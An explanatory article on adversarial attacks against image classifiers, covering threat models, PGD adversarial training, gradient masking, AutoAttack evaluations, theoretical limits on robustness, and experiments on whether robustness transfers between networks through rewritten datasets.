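# Is adversarial robustness a portable property of a neural network?

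## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have known since 2013 that such a network can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still fail when someone alters a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. A network is adversarially robust if it still gives correct answers after such changes. Making a network robust from scratch takes a lot of computation, which is one reason researchers have tried to transfer robustness from a network that has it to one that lacks it. Whether they have succeeded depends on how they measure robustness, and many published measurements have turned out to be wrong.

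### What the attacker may change

The threat model defines "slightly" by specifying which changes an attacker is allowed to make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the allowed set as all valid images whose distance from the original is at most some budget ε. An image in this set is an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong but gets the original right.

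Most work measures changes to a picture with one of two distances. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. The network therefore receives 3,072 numbers, which run from 0 to 255 in the image file and from 0 to 1 after rescaling. The ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") distance between two pictures is the largest change in any single number. Under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once, each by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker may change one number by half its range, or all the numbers by about 2.3 steps each. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids. The half-range change to one number is about 16 times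 what the ℓ∞ budget permits, while changing every number by the full 8 steps gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes and bigger pictures, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

Evaluators also have to specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Claims of robustness normally refer to the white-box setting, which is harder for the defender.

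### Training against the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L, a number measuring how wrong the network's answers are, small on average over images x and their labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

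Here S is the threat model and δ is one permitted change. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the change that most increases the loss at the current weights. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the whole expression were close to zero, almost no permitted change could fool the network. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training uses the worst change that a practical attack finds.

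That attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss. One step reads

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each input number. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the gradient's sign. It moves every number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, then returns any number that has gone past the limit to that limit (the projection Π). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 under a budget of 8/255, starting from a random point within the budget. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original picture and 105 after the random start. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises the value to 107.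 If the gradient is still positive, the second step raises the value to 109, which is nine away from the original, so the projection returns it to 108. The other 3,071 values move at the same time by the same rule. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step as large as the whole budget.

After PGD alters an image, the training algorithm treats it as an ordinary example with its original label, updates the weights and moves on to the next batch. Because each update changes the weights, the attack has to start afresh every time. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

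Using PGD in place of the true maximum is justified by experiment rather than proof. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained with PGD. Croce and Hein used stronger attacks on the group's CIFAR-10 network and measured 44.04% accuracy under attack, compared with the 47.04% originally reported.

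### Two accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. An attacker is always allowed to leave an input unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy each mean little without the other. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a conventionally trained network with 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Even an adversarially trained network can end up with no robust accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports one that was trained against FGSM with a budget of 8/255 and finished with 84.89% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

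Robust accuracy alone is also misleading, and so is the ratio of robust to clean accuracy. A network that answers "cat" to everything keeps all of its clean accuracy under attack, even though that accuracy is only 10%. RobustBench includes a small network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness that keeps almost three quarters of its clean accuracy under attack, while the Mądry network keeps half. But the small network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, so its robust accuracy is lower than the Mądry network's.

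Good adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with conventionally trained ones. Where figures existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ threat model, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100. These gaps are approximate because the conventional figures come from published papers and model libraries with differing training recipes. Still, they are large enough that a method which raises a target network's robust accuracy but lowers its clean accuracy may only have moved the network along a known trade-off.

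### When gradients mislead

Clean accuracy is measured by counting correct predictions on unmodified inputs. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where the one used failed. A defender therefore has to show that no attack works, while a critic can refute the claim of robustness with one successful attack.

The classic error is to mistake gradient masking for robustness. Gradient masking leaves an attack such as PGD without useful gradients, so it fails to find adversarial examples that a better attack would find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, each within the threat model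 stated in the defence's own paper.

The repairs were often simple. Some defences pass the picture through a filter that has no usable derivative. Since the filtered picture is nearly identical to the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the filter as normal when computing the network's answer, but pretended it did nothing when computing the gradient. Against defences that randomise the input, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Where a long chain of computations made gradients vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in other variables.

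Masking does not require exotic machinery. A classifier turns its raw scores z, the logits, into probabilities p, and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss for correct class y is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is so confident that $p_y$ is practically 1, every term in the gradient is practically zero and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein give the example of a CIFAR-10 network that still classified 79.67% of the test images correctly under a cross-entropy attack, although its robust accuracy was at most 40.22%.

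Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that an evaluator can check for: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks found none. An attack should also succeed more often as its budget grows, and every time if its budget is unlimited. These checks are especially important for methods that try to transfer robustness by manipulating gradients.

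### AutoAttack and the re-evaluation of 2020

Part of the problem was that the people proposing a defence also chose and tuned the attacks on it. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any one of them succeeds:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
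- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This divides one difference between logits by another, so that rescaling the logits cancels out. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB searches for the smallest change that carries the picture across the boundary into a wrong class, again for nine classes, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget.
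- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

Combining different attacks helps with models on which some of them fail. The k-Winners-Take-All defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB had no effect on it, but Square Attack alone reduced that accuracy to 20.44%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. RobustBench now lists it at 7.40%, after an evaluation with many more restarts.

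Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, most of them for CIFAR-10. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points and eight by more than 30. The remaining model scored 0.03 points higher. Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks, a defence that shapes the network's gradients, fell from 15.5% to 0.26%. Models trained with standard adversarial training or close variants of it mostly lost a few points, and they made up nearly all of the most robust models in the comparison.

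AutoAttack has since become the usual way to measure robustness, although Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum test. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models with AutoAttack, and the *RobustBench* paper invites outside evaluations with attacks adapted to the individual defence. AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of one entry, in which researchers added a new block to an existing network with 66.56% robust accuracy. AutoAttack gave the combination 71.28%, but when evaluators included adversarial examples made for the original network, the figure fell to 64.20%, which is lower than the original network's score.

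Many papers still report only PGD accuracy, which is higher than accuracy under AutoAttack. The gap varies from model to model, so no fixed correction can convert one figure into the other. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports a CIFAR-10 network with 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) score 1.6 to 4.3 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack.

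### Where the benchmarks stand

| Dataset and threat model | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | Bunzel |

The ImageNet and ℓ2 figures deserve some caution because they were measured only with AutoAttack. Both are for MeanSparse, an operator added to an already robust network. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ threat model, MeanSparse's robust accuracy was 75.28% against AutoAttack but fell to 73.10% when evaluators adapted the attack to it, dropping it from first place.

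Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard's most recent model dated from 2024. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports a higher result that is not on the leaderboard. Its 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet would be about nine points above the leaderboard's best if the attack budget was the same 4/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues hold the CIFAR-10 record, with a very large network trained mostly on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. From the way robustness grew with model size, data and image quality, they predict that it will plateau near 90%. AutoAttack beat their best model on 2,629 test images, and they judged that 727 of these, once attacked, no longer fitted their original label. In some, the attack had in effect turned the animal into a different one. The judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4, so the exact share is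 uncertain, but the finding makes 100% a doubtful target. It is fairer to compare a network that received its robustness from elsewhere with what adversarial training on its own data would have achieved.

### Features, and ways of reusing them

Much of the work on moving robustness between networks builds on a distinction between robust and non-robust features. A feature is any quantity f(x) computed from the input that helps to predict the label. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can alter the picture so that the feature points to the wrong label. The outline of a dog might be a robust feature, and a faint texture that happens to accompany dogs in the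 dataset a non-robust one. Conventional training uses both kinds because both raise clean accuracy, while adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features. Researchers have tested this account by building a dataset meant to contain only robust features. Robustness is defined relative to a threat model and a set of labelled data, so a feature that is robust for one task need not be robust for another. Robust classifiers also do not necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed and showed them to 60 people. On the images designed to set a given classifier against another, it matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance, whereas the majority view of other people matched them at least 85% of the time. Those images were hard by design, but 17 other robust models that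 were not used to make them also agreed with people less (67.3%) than people agreed with one another (81.3%).

A network trained on one dataset can be reused on another in several ways. Frozen features are the numbers the network outputs for each new input when its weights stay fixed. A linear probe is a single new layer trained to predict the new labels from those features. Full fine-tuning continues training on the new data and can change every weight, including those that made the features robust.

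## What portable robustness would mean, and what the task rules out

Reusing a network's frozen features or fine-tuning it may not pass on its robustness. In a transfer experiment, the source is a robust network together with the task it learned, and the target is the network or task meant to benefit. The medium is whatever passes between them, such as features, gradients, a change to the weights or a set of training images. Robustness transfers if the medium raises the target's robust accuracy above what ordinary training achieves.

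### Three claims about portability

The strong claim is that the size of this gain does not depend on how similar the source and target are. Domain similarity is how alike the two sets of inputs are, by some stated measure. Model similarity is how alike the two networks are in architecture, starting weights or internal representations. If the strong claim were true, a network that is robust on photographs of animals would help a network of another design read X-rays as much as it helps a near-copy of itself on more photographs of animals.

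The weak claim is that there is a gain when source and target are similar, and one well-measured success is enough to establish it. The strong claim is much harder to establish, because experimenters would have to vary domain similarity and model similarity separately and find the same gain throughout.

The task-relative claim treats robustness as a relation between a network, a distribution of inputs, their labels and an attacker, so nobody can say whether a network is robust without specifying the other three. The claim is compatible with the weak claim, since similar tasks may have similar requirements. It conflicts with the strong claim, at least if "gain" means percentage points of robust accuracy, because some tasks may leave less room for a gain than others.

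### Stability and robust accuracy

A network can keep the same answer under attack and still be wrong. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines two terms for a classifier g, an input x with label y, and a budget ε. The classifier is robust at x if g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ within ε of x, and astute at x if g(x′) = y for every such x′. The share of inputs at which a classifier is robust measures its stability, and the share at which it is astute is its robust accuracy.

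A constant classifier, such as a network that answers "cat" to everything, is perfectly stable on every dataset and against every attacker. This kind of stability is worthless, even though it transfers to any task.

Useful networks can also score much higher on stability than on robust accuracy. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) reports both measures for a network trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with greatly increased contrast. The network's stability was 98.4%, but its robust accuracy was 79.4%, mainly because a fifth of its answers were wrong before any attack.

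The distinction also affects how to read the theory. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) notes that many papers on the inevitability of adversarial examples use the stability sense, in which an attack succeeds if it changes the answer. In other papers, it succeeds if the answer differs from the correct label of the altered input. The two definitions can disagree when the alteration changes the true class, as it did for some of the pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues inspected.

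### Transferring robustness and transferring attacks

Attack transfer occurs when an adversarial example made for one model also works against another. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) measured it in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. They altered pictures to make one network give a chosen wrong answer, then counted how often the pictures that worked made a second network give the same wrong answer. The second network had either the same architecture with different starting weights or a different architecture.

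A network may resist adversarial examples made for another network and still fail on examples made for itself, so low attack transfer does not show that it is robust. High attack transfer does not show that the source network lacks robustness either. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that attacks made using robust classifiers work better on other networks than attacks made using conventional ones. A network whose robustness researchers want to transfer may therefore also be a good source of attacks on other networks.

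The term "universal perturbation" also causes confusion. It means one fixed change that fools a given network on a large share of pictures, but that change may not fool other networks. In Park and colleagues' comparison, universal perturbations transferred to other networks less well than perturbations made for individual pictures.

### The share of the gap closed

A gain of ten points means more on a task where adversarial training adds 20 points than on one where it adds 60. To compare targets, let R₀ be the target's robust accuracy after ordinary training, R_A its robust accuracy after its own adversarial training, and R_T its robust accuracy after transfer. The share of the gap closed is

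$$s = \frac{R_T - R_0}{R_A - R_0}$$

The attack and its budget have to be the same for all three measurements. A negative share means the transfer reduced robustness, and a share above 100% means it beat adversarial training. If adversarial training brings no gain, the share is undefined.

The share is also easy to inflate. A conventional CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of about 0%, and the network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% under strong attack. Replacing the conventional network with one that labels every image "cat" raises robust accuracy to 10%, which closes 23% of that gap. If the current record of 73.71% is the reference instead, the same useless replacement closes 14%. Any report of the share should therefore include the clean accuracy after transfer and a description of the adversarial training that produced R_A.

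### The same inputs with different labels

A small example shows how much the labels matter. Each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is +1 or −1, x₂ is +0.1 or −0.1, and all four combinations are equally common. The attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.2.

Suppose the label is the sign of x₁. The attacker can lower x₁ from 1 to 0.8, or raise it from −1 to −0.8, but cannot change its sign. A classifier that returns the sign of x₁ has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy.

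Now suppose the label is the sign of x₂, with the same inputs and the same attacker. A classifier that returns the sign of x₂ still has 100% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is zero, because the attacker can move x₂ from 0.1 to −0.1 or back. The inputs (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have different labels, and the attacker can move both to (1, 0). Any answer at (1, 0) is wrong for one of them, so a classifier can be robust on at most one of the two. The same is true of the pair with x₁ = −1, so no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy. A constant classifier reaches that limit.

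When the robust x₁ network is reused on the x₂ task, its feature is as stable as before, but x₁ is independent of the new label. Any classifier that uses x₁ alone therefore has 50% clean accuracy, and one that depends only on the sign of x₁ also has 50% robust accuracy. Ordinary training gave 0% robust accuracy and the maximum is 50%, so the transfer closes the entire gap with a classifier that performs at chance.

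Changing the attacker changes the result again. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker cannot flip the sign of x₂, so a classifier that uses it has 100% robust accuracy without special training. Replacing that feature with x₁ would now cut robust accuracy to 50%. Multiplying x₂ by ten would protect the label just as effectively as shrinking the budget, without changing any labels.

### Does robustness belong to the network alone?

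The robustness that matters to someone using a classifier is robust accuracy, which can change when only the labels change. A property of the network alone cannot change while the network stays the same, so this kind of robustness is not a property of the network alone.

Even if robustness is defined as stability, which requires no labels, it still requires a set of inputs. A classifier that kept its answer under every permitted change to every possible picture, including random noise, would have to give the same answer to everything, because a chain of these small changes connects any two pictures. A useful network can therefore be stable only on some pictures, and the task determines which ones matter.

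The dependence on labels is certain in the two-coordinate example, but that example is artificially small. Ding and colleagues describe a similar case with any number of dimensions. The inputs are d numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one labelling, the label depends on whether a single chosen number exceeds one half. An attacker can then change the correct classifier's answer only when that number is within ε of one half, which happens for a share 2ε of the inputs. In the other labelling, the label depends on whether the sum of all the numbers exceeds d/2. The attacker then succeeds on at least

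$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

of the inputs. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture and a budget of 8/255, the single-number labelling gives 6.3% and the sum gives at least 91.7%. Adding 8/255 to every number moves the sum by about 96, whereas the sum of 3,072 random numbers has a standard deviation of only 16. These figures are for the perfectly accurate classifier. A constant classifier would be wrong on half the inputs in both cases.

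The weakest part of the argument is the inference that, because robust accuracy depends on the task, the network itself has nothing that transfers to other tasks. Solubility is a property of salt, even though salt dissolves only when there is water. Similarly, a network might have features that hardly change when an attacker alters the input, and these would help on every task whose labels they predict. The argument refutes the idea that a network has the same robust accuracy on every task. It does not show how useful a robust network's features are on other tasks, which depends on how much real tasks differ.

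### Changing the pictures and keeping the labels

Real tasks differ in their inputs as well as their labels, and Ding and colleagues tested how much the inputs matter. They made several versions of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which a person would still recognise the same objects or digits. For CIFAR-10 they changed the contrast by applying

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}$$

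to each colour value x between 0 and 1. At p = 2 the picture stays as it was. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16, and as p grows all values move towards 0 or 1. For MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white already, they blurred the edges of the digits to create more greys, or removed the greys by rounding.

For each version, the group trained one network normally and another adversarially, then tested both on that version. The results therefore show how much robustness adversarial training can reach on each version, not how well one fixed network performs on unfamiliar pictures. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

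| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower contrast (p = 1) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
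| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, strongest blurring | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

Raising the contrast of CIFAR-10 from its original level to p = 16 lowered clean accuracy under ordinary training by about two points but raised robust accuracy under adversarial training by 36 points. A researcher who transferred robustness to both versions of the dataset could easily see very different gains, even with the same source, classes and method.

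The measurements used PGD, so gradient masking could have inflated some of them, for instance if a network for black-and-white pictures learned a sharp threshold. One result from Ding and colleagues avoids this problem because they used a training method that gives a mathematical guarantee covering every permitted change, including those PGD would miss. The robust error was at most 3.00% on black-and-white MNIST, compared with 37.70% on the original.

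It is less clear why contrast matters so much. Robust accuracy barely changed when Ding and colleagues let the attack push pixels below 0 or above 1, so the fact that pixels near those limits normally leave the attacker less room seems to explain little of the effect. Greater contrast also moves the classes further apart, and this distance correlated with robustness across the versions, but it was not a full explanation. When the group rescaled original and black-and-white MNIST until their classes were as far apart as those of a blurred version, the networks' robust accuracies still differed: 94.9% for the original, 98.5% for black-and-white and 89.6% for the blurred version.

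In the experiment, the attacker changed the picture after the contrast was increased, so the results do not show that increasing the contrast is a good defence. A defender who adjusts the picture after the attack magnifies the attack too. At p = 16, the adjustment leaves a mid-grey value of 0.5 unchanged, but if an attacker first raises that value by 8/255, the adjustment turns it into 0.85. The high-contrast pictures are an easier task, but putting a contrast filter in front of an existing network does not turn the original task into that one.

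### Tasks on which every classifier is vulnerable

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved that some tasks limit robustness so tightly that no transfer could help, and stated the conditions. They treat pictures as points in a cube with one dimension for each colour value. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to some class c. The rest of the cube is then so large that, by an isoperimetric inequality, almost every point in the cube is either in it or within a fairly short distance of it. This leaves very little volume inside the region of c that is safely away from its edge. If the pictures of class c are spread out, few of them can fit there.

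The theorem puts a number on "spread out". Let U_c be the highest density of class c anywhere in the cube, where a density of 1 means that the class is spread perfectly evenly. For an ℓ2 budget ε, the probability that a random picture from class c is either misclassified or open to attack is at least

$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

With an evenly spread class and the usual budget of 0.5, this comes to 93%. No architecture, training method or transferred feature can avoid it.

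Real classes of pictures are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. At a budget of 0.5, the bound falls to zero once U_c exceeds about 15. If every colour value in a class kept to one half of its range, which is a mild restriction on a single value, U_c would be at least 2 to the power 3,072 for pictures with 3,072 values, and the bound would stay at zero until the budget reached about 18. The theorem is weaker still for the ℓ∞ distance, because the formula is the same but only budgets below 1 make sense. Shafahi and colleagues found that this weakness is largely genuine, since some regions of the cube grow very slowly when an attacker can move every coordinate a little.

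They list other ways out. A classifier might answer "don't know" over most of the cube, although an attacker could then make the classifier useless by pushing pictures into that region. Adversarial examples might exist but take too much computation to find. Reducing the number of input dimensions might also help, provided the classifier does not lose accuracy.

Adding dimensions does not by itself make a task harder. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST pictures by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the ℓ2 change needed to fool every possible classifier, just as it doubles the ℓ2 norm of the picture. Enlarged MNIST has 3,136 dimensions and CIFAR-10 has 3,072, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The group attributes at least part of the difference to CIFAR-10's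 more varied classes. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance used, which is close to the task-relative claim.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start from a different assumption. They suppose that a smooth generator turns random vectors of d numbers into pictures, and that moving a vector by one unit moves the picture by at most L. If no class contains more than half of the pictures, an attacker with budget η can change the answer on at least

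$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

of them. For η = 2L this is 83%. After rescaling, a typical picture has a size of about the square root of d, so a change of 2L is relatively small when d is large and the generator is smooth. The theorem concerns stability, since an attack counts whenever the answer changes. The condition on class sizes is what excludes the constant classifier. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers which agree on nearly all pictures share changes that fool both. Attack transfer can therefore arise from the data alone, even if the two networks have nothing else in common.

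On CIFAR-10, with a generator that takes 100 random numbers, the theorem implies that a change of 10% of a picture's size is enough to alter the answer on at least a quarter of the pictures. For an actual adversarially trained network, 0.2% was enough. The network was about fifty times more fragile than the theorem requires, so the theorem cannot explain most of its fragility.

Later work has extended the theory without closing that gap. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives limits that hold even for classifiers that make no errors on unaltered inputs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the geometric approach to randomly weighted convolutional networks, the type usually used for images.

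### Why standard benchmarks leave room for transfer

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the closest picture with a different label. In CIFAR-10's training set, the smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094, three times the budget, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples. The smallest distances between test pictures and training pictures with different labels were slightly larger.

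If different classes are always more than twice the attacker's budget apart, a classifier that assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. An attacker with budget ε can move a picture at most ε from its own class, which leaves every other class more than ε away. The two-coordinate example fits this rule. With a budget of 0.2, the classes have to be more than 0.4 apart. They are 2 apart when the label is the sign of x₁, but only 0.2 apart when it is the sign of x₂.

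This does not contradict the theorems on inevitable vulnerability. Classes with such wide gaps between them have to be concentrated in small parts of the cube, which makes U_c large and the theorem's bound vacuous. The disagreement is about which assumption describes real pictures, and for the standard benchmarks Yang and colleagues have the better evidence. Their evidence is incomplete, because they measured distances between the pictures in a dataset, whereas the proof requires the distances between all the pictures that could belong to each class. There may be pictures between a photograph of a cat and one of a dog that people would find ambiguous. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that such pictures must be rare, since they do not appear in the test sets.

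Knowing that a robust classifier exists does not help anyone find it. The construction requires the distance to every possible member of each class, so it differs from a classifier that looks for the nearest training picture. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a PGD accuracy of about 93% on its training pictures and 43.5% on the test pictures, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new examples. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised one method's PGD accuracy on the test set from 48.6% to 52.3%.

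Nothing transferred from another network can raise robust accuracy above that of the task's robust Bayes classifier, which is the highest the labels and the attacker allow. But if the target network lacks the examples or the training method to find a better rule, a robust source network might supply what is missing. On the standard benchmarks, most of the shortfall in robust accuracy seems to come from these limits on learning.

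### Transferring robustness through a dataset

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of whether data can carry robustness from one network to another. They used an adversarially trained network to rewrite the CIFAR-10 training pictures, then trained a new network on the rewritten pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks.

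To rewrite a picture x with label y, they first recorded the output g(x) of the robust network's second-to-last layer, which contains the features that it uses to choose a class. They then took an unrelated picture from the dataset and altered it step by step to make its features match, by solving

$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r) - g(x)\rVert_2$$

The result, x_r, received the label y. The starting picture was unrelated to y, so features left over from it should not help predict the label. Only the features that the robust network uses should remain useful.

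The new network was much more robust than one trained on the original pictures. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a conventional network in place of the robust one, and the resulting dataset produced almost no robustness. They found the same pattern when the new network's architecture differed from the source's, so the pictures did not simply encode the source's weights.

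In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks and a larger budget. The share of the gap closed can be calculated from the published figures.

| Threat model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training on rewritten pictures | Adversarial training | Share of gap closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 0.25 | 4.49% | 48.20% | 82.48% | 56% | Ilyas and colleagues |
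| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.0% | 21.85% | 70.90% | 31% | Ilyas and colleagues |
| ℓ∞, 3/255 | 3.7% | 42.2% | 83.2% | 48% | Crawford and colleagues |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 61.6% | 2% | Crawford and colleagues |

The rewritten pictures transferred about half of the robustness that adversarial training provides against weak attacks, but almost none at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy was also lower, at 85.40% in the original experiment, compared with 90.83% for adversarial training and 95.25% for ordinary training.

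The experiment supports the weak claim, and for small budgets it does so across architectures. However, it is a very easy test of domain similarity, because the source and target had the same classes and the same original pictures. Even so, a slight difference between domains reduced robustness. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rewritten training pictures and 62.49% on test pictures rewritten in the same way, but it fell about 14 points further, to 48.27%, on ordinary test pictures.

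For some years it was unclear why the effect fades at larger budgets. One possibility was that some adversarial examples alter non-robust features, while others exploit quirks of a single network. Rewritten pictures might remove the non-robust features but leave the quirks exploitable. Crawford and colleagues tested this by training four more copies of each network from different starting weights. A change that fools one network and also strongly affects the copies has probably altered a feature they all learned from the data, while one that hardly affects the copies has exploited a quirk.

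The quirks were a small part of the problem. At 8/255, fewer than one in ten successful attacks on the network trained on rewritten pictures left the copies nearly unaffected, even by the group's most generous threshold. Most attacks altered features that the copies shared, so non-robust features had come back. Crawford and colleagues then used the new network to rewrite the pictures again. The results looked more like pictures rewritten with a conventional network than like those rewritten with the original robust one.

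Springer and colleagues' experiments suggest how non-robust features can return in pictures meant to exclude them. They trained a network on pictures with random labels, each altered slightly so that a conventional network saw the assigned class. Only non-robust features should have helped predict those labels. They then tested the network on pictures that had been rewritten with a robust network and should have contained no useful non-robust features. It still got 23.4% right, where guessing would give 10%. Robust features might have leaked into the training labels, so they also trained a network on pictures whose robust features pointed to the wrong class. That network got 14.3% right. They conclude that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features detect, such as the whiskers of a cat.

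If so, nobody can remove the non-robust features from a dataset and keep the robust ones intact. A network that learns from pictures of whole cats can still come to rely on the whiskers. Crawford and colleagues likewise conclude that the features a network learns depend on how it processes the pictures as well as on what the pictures contain. Adversarial training corrects this reliance during learning, whereas a new network trained on a rewritten dataset can develop it again.

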